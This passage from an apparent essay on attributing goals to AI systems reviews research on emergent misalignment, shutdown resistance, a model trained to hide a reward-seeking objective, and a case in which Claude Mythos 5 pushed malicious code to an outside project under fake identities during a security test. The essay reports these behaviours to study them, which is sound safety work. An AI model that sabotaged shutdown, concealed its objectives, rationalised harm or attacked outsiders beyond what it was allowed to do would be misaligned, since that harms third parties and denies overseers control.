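J = P + τh(P)

Here h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), which is largest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. The number τ therefore sets how far training falls short of producing a perfect agent. Without distractors, the goal's value stops increasing at 1/τ. At Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698, that value is about 1.43, so the agent reaches a lone goal about 81 per cent of the time.

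If the simulated stage runs to completion, its whole effect on w fits in one formula:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old(φ)) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The lists w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and the formula projects w onto it, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on the surface. A second stage then projects the resulting w onto the surface for the second goal. The nearest point on that surface depends on where w started, so some trace of the first goal usually remains.

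The table works through three training histories using Brown and Young's fitted numbers. For simplicity, it assumes that every value starts at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.68 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

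After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape gains much less than it would from a fresh start. The agents in the first and last rows have the same final task and do it equally well. But in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the first-row agent should go to the cross about 50 per cent of the time and to the ring 29 per cent, while the last-row agent should go to the cross 28 per cent of the time and to the ring 51 per cent. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned to expect food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

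### How well the forecasts carried over

The method uses some out-of-distribution evidence. Brown and Young chose the 57 numbers that make up the saliency matrix, τ and the starting value to fit their agents' choices in the test mazes. But all the agents share these numbers, so an observer who has them can forecast a new agent's choices from its training history alone.

Brown and Young measured error by the average divergence between the predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect match. Assigning equal probability to choosing each object and to choosing neither scored 0.368. The method scored 0.151 on the agents used to fit it and 0.153 on agents whose training histories they had left out of the fitting.

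A harder test was to fit the 57 numbers only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from guessing. A version that considered only the last goal had an error of 0.264, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.202, so the order of training made only a small difference overall. Brown and Young think their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

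They used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training. They also trained each agent from a single random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents with the same training can prefer different things. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits objects with only a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

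Somebody also has to choose the features. For the parcel robot, an engineer could list "medicine" and "red label" as features and test similar robots to find out which feature gains value faster. If the engineer never thought of the labels, the forecast could not take them into account.

### A result that surprised specialists

Choosing the right features is much harder when the system is a language model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. It said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who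 was tired of her husband hire a hitman. The newer GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time after the same fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the answers mattered, as well as their content. This makes it harder to infer a goal from the training data, because the same code had different effects depending on the conversation it appeared in.

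*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states in its supplement that, to the best of the researchers' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the researchers, describes a small survey his team ran. They asked people to predict the outcome without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports a pre-registered survey in which experts also failed to predict it. These surveys show that the specialists lacked a good theory of how fine-tuning generalises, though a forecast may still have been possible.

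Evans now thinks simplicity is part of the explanation. Training an assistant to write sneaky code could make it malicious only when writing Python, or malicious in general. Generally malicious characters are far more common in the text that language models learn from. But Evans acknowledges that networks can also learn very specific habits, and that nobody has a full explanation.

Other experiments Evans describes show that a useful training history has to include more than what the data is about. In one, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls, about 60 per cent of the time. The preference carried over when both models came from the same original model, but not when one was a GPT model and the other a Llama model. Nobody could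 have predicted the preference by reading the numbers, but someone who knew which model had written them would at least have had a reason to check for it.

A good record of a model's training can also help a tester decide what to ask. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on a large set of ordinary recipes mixed with a few poisonous seafood ones. The model gave sensible advice on how to make money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. A tester who knew about the recipes would have thought to ask about the sea.

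### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

Later researchers have had some success at predicting where the harmful behaviour will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then measured how far its activations on each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to the average tended to draw more harmful responses. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

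This is a good predictor of which prompts will bring out the problem, but not of whether a given dataset will cause it at all. The figure also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the responses in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that worked best. Adding a few random pieces of text to the end of a prompt could considerably change how harmful the responses were, and distance failed to predict these changes.

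*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards. Both methods need the original model's activations, so they combine the training history with internal evidence. Distance does not settle whether fine-tuning will cause a particular failure. The forecasters in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predict this from the training data, the model and the situation in which people will test it. Using these forecasts, a classifier found harmful training examples that OpenAI's filter had missed.

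### What changed inside the models

Several groups have found internal features that control emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues review a study by OpenAI researchers, who broke a model's activations down into simpler components. Training on insecure code strengthened a component that the researchers called a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to coding. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that some of the reasoning models in that study mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Other groups reduced a model's harmful answers by removing certain directions from its activations.

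Li and colleagues found that the direction associated with misalignment can vary with the training data, which limits its use as a general warning sign. Models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had similar directions, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. A model trained on the medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found only limited evidence of stable internal signs. It attributed one apparent effect, a very quick return to good behaviour, largely to differences in the length of the training responses.

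A model's original character doesn't disappear when later training misaligns it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. The researchers took a direction for honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one. The rate fell to between 21 and 24 per cent, so the misaligned model still used much the same direction for honesty.

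### A real goal or a useful summary

An instrumentalist can accept Brown and Young's ten numbers, w. Brown and Young calculated w from a list of training objects without looking inside any agent, and they don't claim that the network stores it. To an instrumentalist, w is useful in the way that a crane's centre of gravity is useful, and saying that an agent values red things is correct because it predicts what the agent will do. Two networks that work in very different ways could have the same w.

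The numbers may reflect how well an agent perceives objects as well as how much it wants them. Agents placed little value on black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. They may not have cared about black objects, or they may have had trouble telling them from the walls. Both explanations lead to the same predictions in these mazes, but they would lead to different ones if the walls were another colour.

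A realist can point out that the agent carries only its weights into the second stage of training, when the mazes with blue diamonds are gone. If it still heads for blue diamonds afterwards, something in those weights must be responsible. A short description also works across hundreds of training histories and pairs of objects. This suggests that the network uses something fairly compact, because thousands of unrelated reactions would be unlikely to change together in such an orderly way.

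The first part of this reply is right, but it shows only that the preference has an internal cause. That cause could be spread through the part of the network that recognises objects, with nothing that works as a separate record of what the agent values. A realist would have better evidence if a researcher found activations that corresponded to the value of red, increased them, and saw the agent's choices shift towards every red object by about the predicted amount, but Brown and Young did not try this.

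Researchers have already done this editing in the language models, and it worked, but what they found is hard to describe as a goal. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The same model may answer a question harmfully once and helpfully the next time, which Evans describes as a mixture of the old persona and several bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. If we predicted that such a model would pursue harm as consistently as an agent with that goal, we would often be wrong. A realist can fairly claim that the researchers found an inner cause, but a description of the model's character predicts its answers better than a goal does.

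## Goal attributions to language models under changed conditions

Many claims about a language model's goals rest on a single transcript. The model does something alarming in a test, its written reasoning seems to reveal a motive, and readers conclude that it has that motive. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warned against this inference in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have been signing for the water and the bird separately.

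Researchers can restore a language model to an earlier situation, change one detail and run it again many times. They could not return Washoe to her encounter with the swan and remove the water. This controlled variation is a good answer to the complaint about anecdotes, but only if the rival explanations predict different results. In three recent cases, researchers attributed a goal to a language model and then changed the conditions.

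### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or tamper with the shutdown program.

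In tests that Palisade reported in May 2025, it asked each model to allow itself to be shut down. OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models all complied. When Palisade left out the request, all three OpenAI models resisted more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted in 9 of 100 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether the models resisted shutdown because they wanted to keep running or because they were unsure which instruction took priority. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main goal. When they reworded the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. They reported that the clarification also stopped o3 and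 o4-mini from resisting. A model that wanted to keep running would have had the same reason to resist after the rewording, so these results suggest that the models were unsure which instruction mattered more.

The models' compliance is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. A model whose drive to stay on was weaker than its drive to follow clear orders would also have complied.

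Palisade's own tests of clearer instructions were less reassuring. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of increasingly firm prompts. The firmest was an instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, with priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell as the instructions became clearer, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

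*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), Palisade's larger study, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed greatly, and some interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. They were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and neither self-preservation nor ambiguity explains the difference.

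A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* offered another explanation for the resistance. Developers train reasoning models on many automatically graded tasks, and the commenter suspected that the models still act as if a hidden grader will score them at the end. If so, they may put finishing the task ahead of anything else in their instructions. If this explanation is correct, models should stop resisting when the prompt describes a scoring rule that deducts points for blocking a shutdown.

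Palisade reported in October 2025 that models resisted shutdown more often when told they would never run again. Self-preservation would explain this, but so would a wish to finish the task, since a model that never runs again can't return to it.

The attribution that has held up best is that these models have a strong tendency to complete their task. Ambiguous instructions seem to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's original setting, but they can't fully explain why models resist after an explicit order to allow it. We would predict that a model whose goal is to survive will resist shutdown even when it has nothing to do, while one whose goal is to finish its task will resist only when a shutdown would leave the task undone. But the second model may be just as willing to get around other obstacles, such as a missing password or a rule about which computers it may use.

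For this reason, a commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* thought that the test missed what was interesting about the behaviour. The main worry about shutdown has been that a system with almost any goal might work out that staying on would help to achieve it, rather than that AI systems would have a built-in desire to exist. Gemini reasoned from an unfinished task to disabling the shutdown, which is a small example of this. However, the same evidence shows that a sentence in the prompt could stop this behaviour.

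### A model with a planted objective

Nobody knew in advance what the models in the shutdown experiments were pursuing, so nobody could check an attribution against the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to have a particular objective and then asking other people to find it.

The objective was to get high scores from reward models. Developers train these networks to predict how highly people would rate a response, then use the predictions as the reward when training a language model. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can earn a high score by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the language model about these flaws by training it on invented documents that described them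 as real discoveries. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws in its answers and left the other five out of this training. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

If the model had learned 47 separate habits, it should have had no tendency to exploit the five held-out flaws. If it had instead learned to do whatever reward models rate highly, it should have combined that goal with what it had read and exploited those five too. It did exploit them, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

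The tic-tac-toe program with a lookup table could not have passed a test like this. The attribution predicted new behaviour from a goal and a belief together, as the intentional stance is meant to do, and it was more specific than the forecasts people have made for emergent misalignment. But Marks and colleagues had chosen both the goal and the beliefs, which an ordinary observer can't do. Their result shows that training can produce a system whose behaviour in new cases follows from a single objective, but not how often ordinary training does this.

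Four teams of researchers then audited the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams used several methods. One was to break the model's activations down into simpler components with a tool called a sparse autoencoder and look for components related to suspicious behaviour. Another was to search the training data. Some methods relied on behaviour alone, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model had been trained to keep its objective secret when writing as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

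The contrast between the teams provides some evidence for the value of looking inside models, but the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the flaws in plain language. A developer whose model picks up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents to find. Because the other group had only one team, the audit also can't show how much of the difference was due to access and how much to skill or luck.

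### An attack during a security test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, investigated a much more serious case from its own July 2026 tests of how well several models could break into computer networks. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

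Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes the worst of these runs. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 decided to get in by adding malicious code to a public software project that it expected a machine in the test network to download. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted the code, emailed the maintainers while posing as a human, and created a second false identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

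In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". This suggested a fairly innocent explanation, that it wanted to complete an authorised exercise and mistakenly believed the maintainer was part of it. A less innocent explanation was that it was willing to harm real people to complete its task. The transcript fits both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what Mythos 5 would have done if it had known more about the maintainer.

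### Replaying the scenario

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating, for example, that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that it was outside the authorised targets, or that an attack would affect real people. When Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, another model simulated the responses to everything it did, so the replays could not affect anyone.

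If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, Mythos 5 should have stopped as the evidence against that belief built up. But it continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section with an order not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to a direct order than to information about who would be harmed.

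Anthropic ran its own replays and found one point where thinking about harm made a large difference. Bot Mutiny reports the figures, and the table below combines them with those of Järviniemi and colleagues.

| Who ran the replay | Where it started | What they changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early in the run | Nothing | Began the attack in 83 per cent of replays |
| Anthropic | Early in the run | Its earlier reasoning now noted that its actions might harm real people | Began the attack in 13 per cent |
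| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Nothing | Stopped by itself in 2 per cent |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | The transcript now showed that it was dealing with real developers | Stopped in 5 per cent |
| UK institute | Just before it submitted the code | 16 clarifications | Continued in all 25 replays |
| UK institute | Just before it submitted the code | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 replays |

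Neither of the simple explanations fits all of these results. If Mythos 5 had only been mistaken about the maintainer, correcting the mistake should have worked late in the attack as well as early. A note about harm also worked at some points, which it should not have done if the model were indifferent to harming people. Anthropic suggests that the model develops a kind of "momentum", so that considerations that would have kept it from starting an attack no longer stop it.

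Momentum describes this pattern more than it explains it, but the idea is useful for prediction because it implies that a warning will do more good before the model has committed to a plan. The difference may also come from what the model was given. In the early replays, Anthropic put the thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas the institute put facts into a summary and left the model to draw the conclusion. Mythos 5 may often act on a concern about harm when it has one, but rarely form one from the facts. Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting the same thought into the model's reasoning at several points in the attack.

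### Reasons that suit the task

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the false belief was real in some sense, but that the task helped produce it. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that concludes whatever would make the current plan acceptable, regardless of the evidence.

The researchers asked several models whether the maintainer was real and checked the answers for 15 kinds of bad argument. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 per cent, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. This assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although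 it was itself released in June 2026.

All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should have made some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

In another experiment, the researchers started with all 16 clarifications in place and questioned Mythos 5 after every step. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during each run. It rated the new evidence as counting against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and as supporting a link in only one.

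One complication is that everyone in the replays really was simulated. Mythos 5 might have noticed this and been right for reasons it didn't give. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the model raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9 per cent of the runs. But they acknowledge relying heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which they can't verify independently.

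If the diagnosis is right, it is a problem for the intentional stance, which works poorly when an agent's beliefs change to suit its plans. An observer who assumed that Mythos 5 believed what the evidence supported and preferred not to hurt anyone would have predicted that it would stop. The observer would predict better by assuming that once Mythos 5 has a plan for finishing the task, it will find a reason to think the plan is allowed.

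### Saying one thing and doing another

The researchers also compared what Mythos 5 did with what it said about the same situation. About four clarifications in the summary were enough for it to say more often than not, when asked directly, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task from the same summary, it attacked as often as before.

In the main comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

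The experiment does not support the conclusion that the models were lying when they answered, or that the answers revealed their real values and the attacks were a lapse. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long and difficult tasks, but they would need details of its training to find out. If so, this would be a failure of generalisation much like those of the maze agents, except that the two behaviours occur in response to the same facts.

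Friedman and Duede distinguish between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose, which may help here. Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as an acceptable target while working on the task and as a real person when asked about harm, which looks more like accepting whatever the activity requires than believing it. Such a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to how it will behave on a long task, so watching it do long tasks is a better way to predict this.

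### Why models hold back

To find out how common this behaviour is, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could try to solve a security challenge by attacking an outsider. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason Järviniemi and colleagues found in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
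|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | Harmful or out of scope |
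| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but their reasoning suggests different forecasts. If an attack became easier, or the model became better at carrying one out, a model that had held back because of practical obstacles might go ahead, while one that had held back because it thought the attack was wrong should not. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are more capable than GPT-5.5 and attacked more often, which fits the first forecast, although they differ from GPT-5.5 in other ways. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because its reasoning was so long that it usually ran out of space before the scenario ended.

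Written reasoning is useful evidence about goals, even though it isn't a reliable report of them. It gave the researchers a reason to distinguish two models that they could not have told apart by counting attacks. They could check the distinction by making the attack easier and seeing which model's behavior changed.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in both sets of experiments. In Anthropic's replays, according to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says the newer models may have been cautious because they realised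 they were being tested.

Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the institute's scenarios, and the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. If a model treats a scenario as a possible test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model was treating its situation as a test. They linked such signs to something the model chose to do in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The most useful experiment would change only the model's suspicion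 that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, so the institute left it out of the main analysis of the replays. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's output includes a claim that its surroundings are simulated. Such claims sometimes also appear in ordinary use. OpenAI found them in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated while it was attacking a real person.

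## Whether safety requires realism about goals

The researchers who replayed the cyberattack learned a good deal about what Mythos 5 would do next without deciding whether it had a goal in the realist's sense. One argument for taking a side is that developers must predict what AI systems will do in situations that nobody has observed. Bellot and colleagues proved that past behaviour often leaves this open, so developers need to know what is inside the system, which is supposed to require realism about goals.

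Developers have good reason to believe in causes inside an AI system, but it doesn't follow that any of those causes is a goal. *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial* borrows an example from Herbert Simon that helps show why. In ordinary use, a bridge is simply a level surface for traffic, and people find out what its materials are like only when the load is too heavy. An engineer predicting what an overloaded bridge will do needs to know about the steel, but doesn't need to believe that the bridge wants to stay up. Whether any of the causes inside an AI system is a goal depends partly on how much a realist demands of a goal.

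If an AI system stored its goals in a slot separate from its abilities, an engineer who could read that slot could predict much of the system's behavior. People are messier than that, yet their friends and employers still predict them fairly well, so useful prediction doesn't require a slot. Assuming a slot where none exists could make forecasts worse. For example, someone who thought goals and abilities were always separate would expect an animal lover to do a factory-farm job as well as anyone else.

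Developers have a stronger reason to look for an explicit objective, because a system that searches for high-scoring plans may find harmful ones that never came up in training. But a system can be dangerous without such an objective, since goal misgeneralization does not require an internal search. And a part of the system that resembles an objective may not control its behavior. For example, the CoinRun agent's critic gave its highest value estimates beside the wall, but the agent ran past the wall.

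The argument works best for the weakest form of realism, which holds that a goal is a lasting internal pattern that causes behaviour in many situations. If we can keep predicting what a system does in new conditions by attributing a goal to it, and nobody is controlling it from outside, something inside it must be producing that behaviour. An instrumentalist can accept this, but the realist also claims that a single pattern causes the behaviour in all those situations, which may be true of some systems and false of others. Developers have good reason to investigate this rather than assume the answer.

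### Evidence and truth-makers

An instrumentalist can use a structure inside an AI system as evidence of how the system will behave, just as a forester counts a tree's rings to learn its age. The rings are excellent evidence that a tree is 80 years old, but the claim is true because the tree sprouted 80 years ago, and it would still be true if the rings had rotted away. Philosophers call whatever makes a claim true its truth-maker. For a realist, a structure inside an AI system is part of the truth-maker for a claim about the system's goal.

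Suppose that the parcel robot is about to move to a hospital that puts white labels on its medicine. The harmful act would be to leave a box of medicine on the shelf, where it would spoil. If the robot's goal is to refrigerate red-labelled parcels, it will do this with a probability of 0.95. If its goal is to keep medicine cold, the probability is 0.05, because it occasionally makes mistakes. Both goals fit everything the robot did in the old post room, and the engineers start with even odds. Their forecast is:

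0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50

The engineers then trace the activations that send a parcel to the refrigerator and find that these depend on colour. Suppose that this finding is nine times as likely if the robot has the red-label goal as if it has the medicine goal. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the red-label goal now has a probability of 0.9. The new forecast is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

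An instrumentalist can accept every step, taking "the robot has the red-label goal" to mean that this description best predicts and explains what the robot would do in a range of situations. The engineers could have learned the factor of nine by training 2,000 similar robots and testing them all with new labels. Suppose half behaved like red-label robots and half like medicine robots, and the colour pattern was present in 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. Of these 1,000 robots with the pattern, 860 left a white-labelled box of medicine on the shelf. This count gives the same forecast of 0.86 without assuming that the pattern is a goal or even that it causes anything. A realist and an instrumentalist deciding whether to release the robot would therefore have the same forecast.

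Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 270 small networks that learned to classify strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every unacceptable string had neither property. A network could therefore classify all the training strings correctly either by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested. Some networks accepted these strings and others rejected them.

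The researchers looked for signs of this difference in the networks' attention heads, which control which parts of the input a network uses. Some heads distinguished the points in a string where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Networks with these heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, even though the researchers had identified the heads using only familiar strings.

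They then removed the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with "violation-detecting" heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as one might expect, but networks with "sign-matching" heads became better at it. The sign-matching heads had been a good predictor that a network would follow the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so.

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, and compare their method to how geneticists can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing any genes. Their result shows that internal evidence can support a forecast of behaviour without causing that behaviour. A realist can reply that the correlation held among networks with similar training and might disappear if the training changed, while a feature that produces the behaviour is more likely to keep producing it. Huang and colleagues provide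 some support for this reply. In their study, the features that caused a language model's answers were better predictors once the questions changed. Forecasters therefore have a practical reason to prefer causal features, whatever they think a goal is.

### The no-miracles argument

Realists about AI goals can extend the point about new situations with an argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific realists believe that the best theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* traces the best-known argument for this view to Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false.

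The same reasoning can apply to goals. Suppose someone attributes a goal to a system and uses it to predict correctly what the system does in hundreds of new situations that have little in common. If nothing in the system corresponded to the goal, this success would be a very unlikely coincidence. A better explanation is that something in the system corresponds to the goal and causes the behavior.

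Bas van Fraassen answered Putnam with an analogy from evolution. Nobody has to ask why mice run from their enemies, because species that could not cope with their enemies no longer exist. Scientists likewise keep only the successful theories, so it is no surprise that current theories succeed. According to *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, van Fraassen held that science aims for theories whose predictions about observable events are all true, though such theories might still be wrong about what nobody can observe.

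Goal attributions are selected in a similar way. Researchers gave up the idea that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin, and then the idea that it wanted to reach the wall, because its behaviour contradicted both. Training also selects behaviour, by weakening tendencies that earn little reward. On van Fraassen's reasoning, the fit between the remaining attributions and the remaining behaviour is unsurprising, and explaining it doesn't require a goal inside the agent.

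*The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends van Fraassen against a common objection. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin pointed out that strict entry rules explain why the Wimbledon finalists are great players, but not why these particular people are great. Explaining that requires mentioning their talents. A realist about goals can likewise accept that people keep only successful attributions and still ask what about this system makes this attribution succeed.

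The paper answers with a story about a company that sells psychic services. A customer picks a random three-digit number, and Clara, the company's assigned psychic, names it correctly. This is impressive until the customer learns that 100,000 people guessed and that the company picked Clara from those who were right. About 100 people would have guessed correctly by luck, so the customer now has little reason to believe that Clara is psychic, even without another explanation of how she in particular got the number right.

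We can test whether Clara was only lucky by asking her for another number. If she was, her chance of getting it right is 1 in 1,000. Testing a goal attribution after a distribution shift is similar. The philosopher James Robert Brown made a related objection to van Fraassen, that most species could not survive a radical change of environment. If an attribution survived only because it happened to fit old behaviour, there is no particular reason for it to keep working after such a change, so the realist's case is stronger when it does.

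But *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* points out that anyone who argues this way has to count the failures. If researchers tried hundreds of attributions and reported only those that survived a shift, some of the survivors could be as lucky as Clara. An instrumentalist can add that careful testing may simply be good at finding attributions that predict well, whether or not the goals they describe are real.

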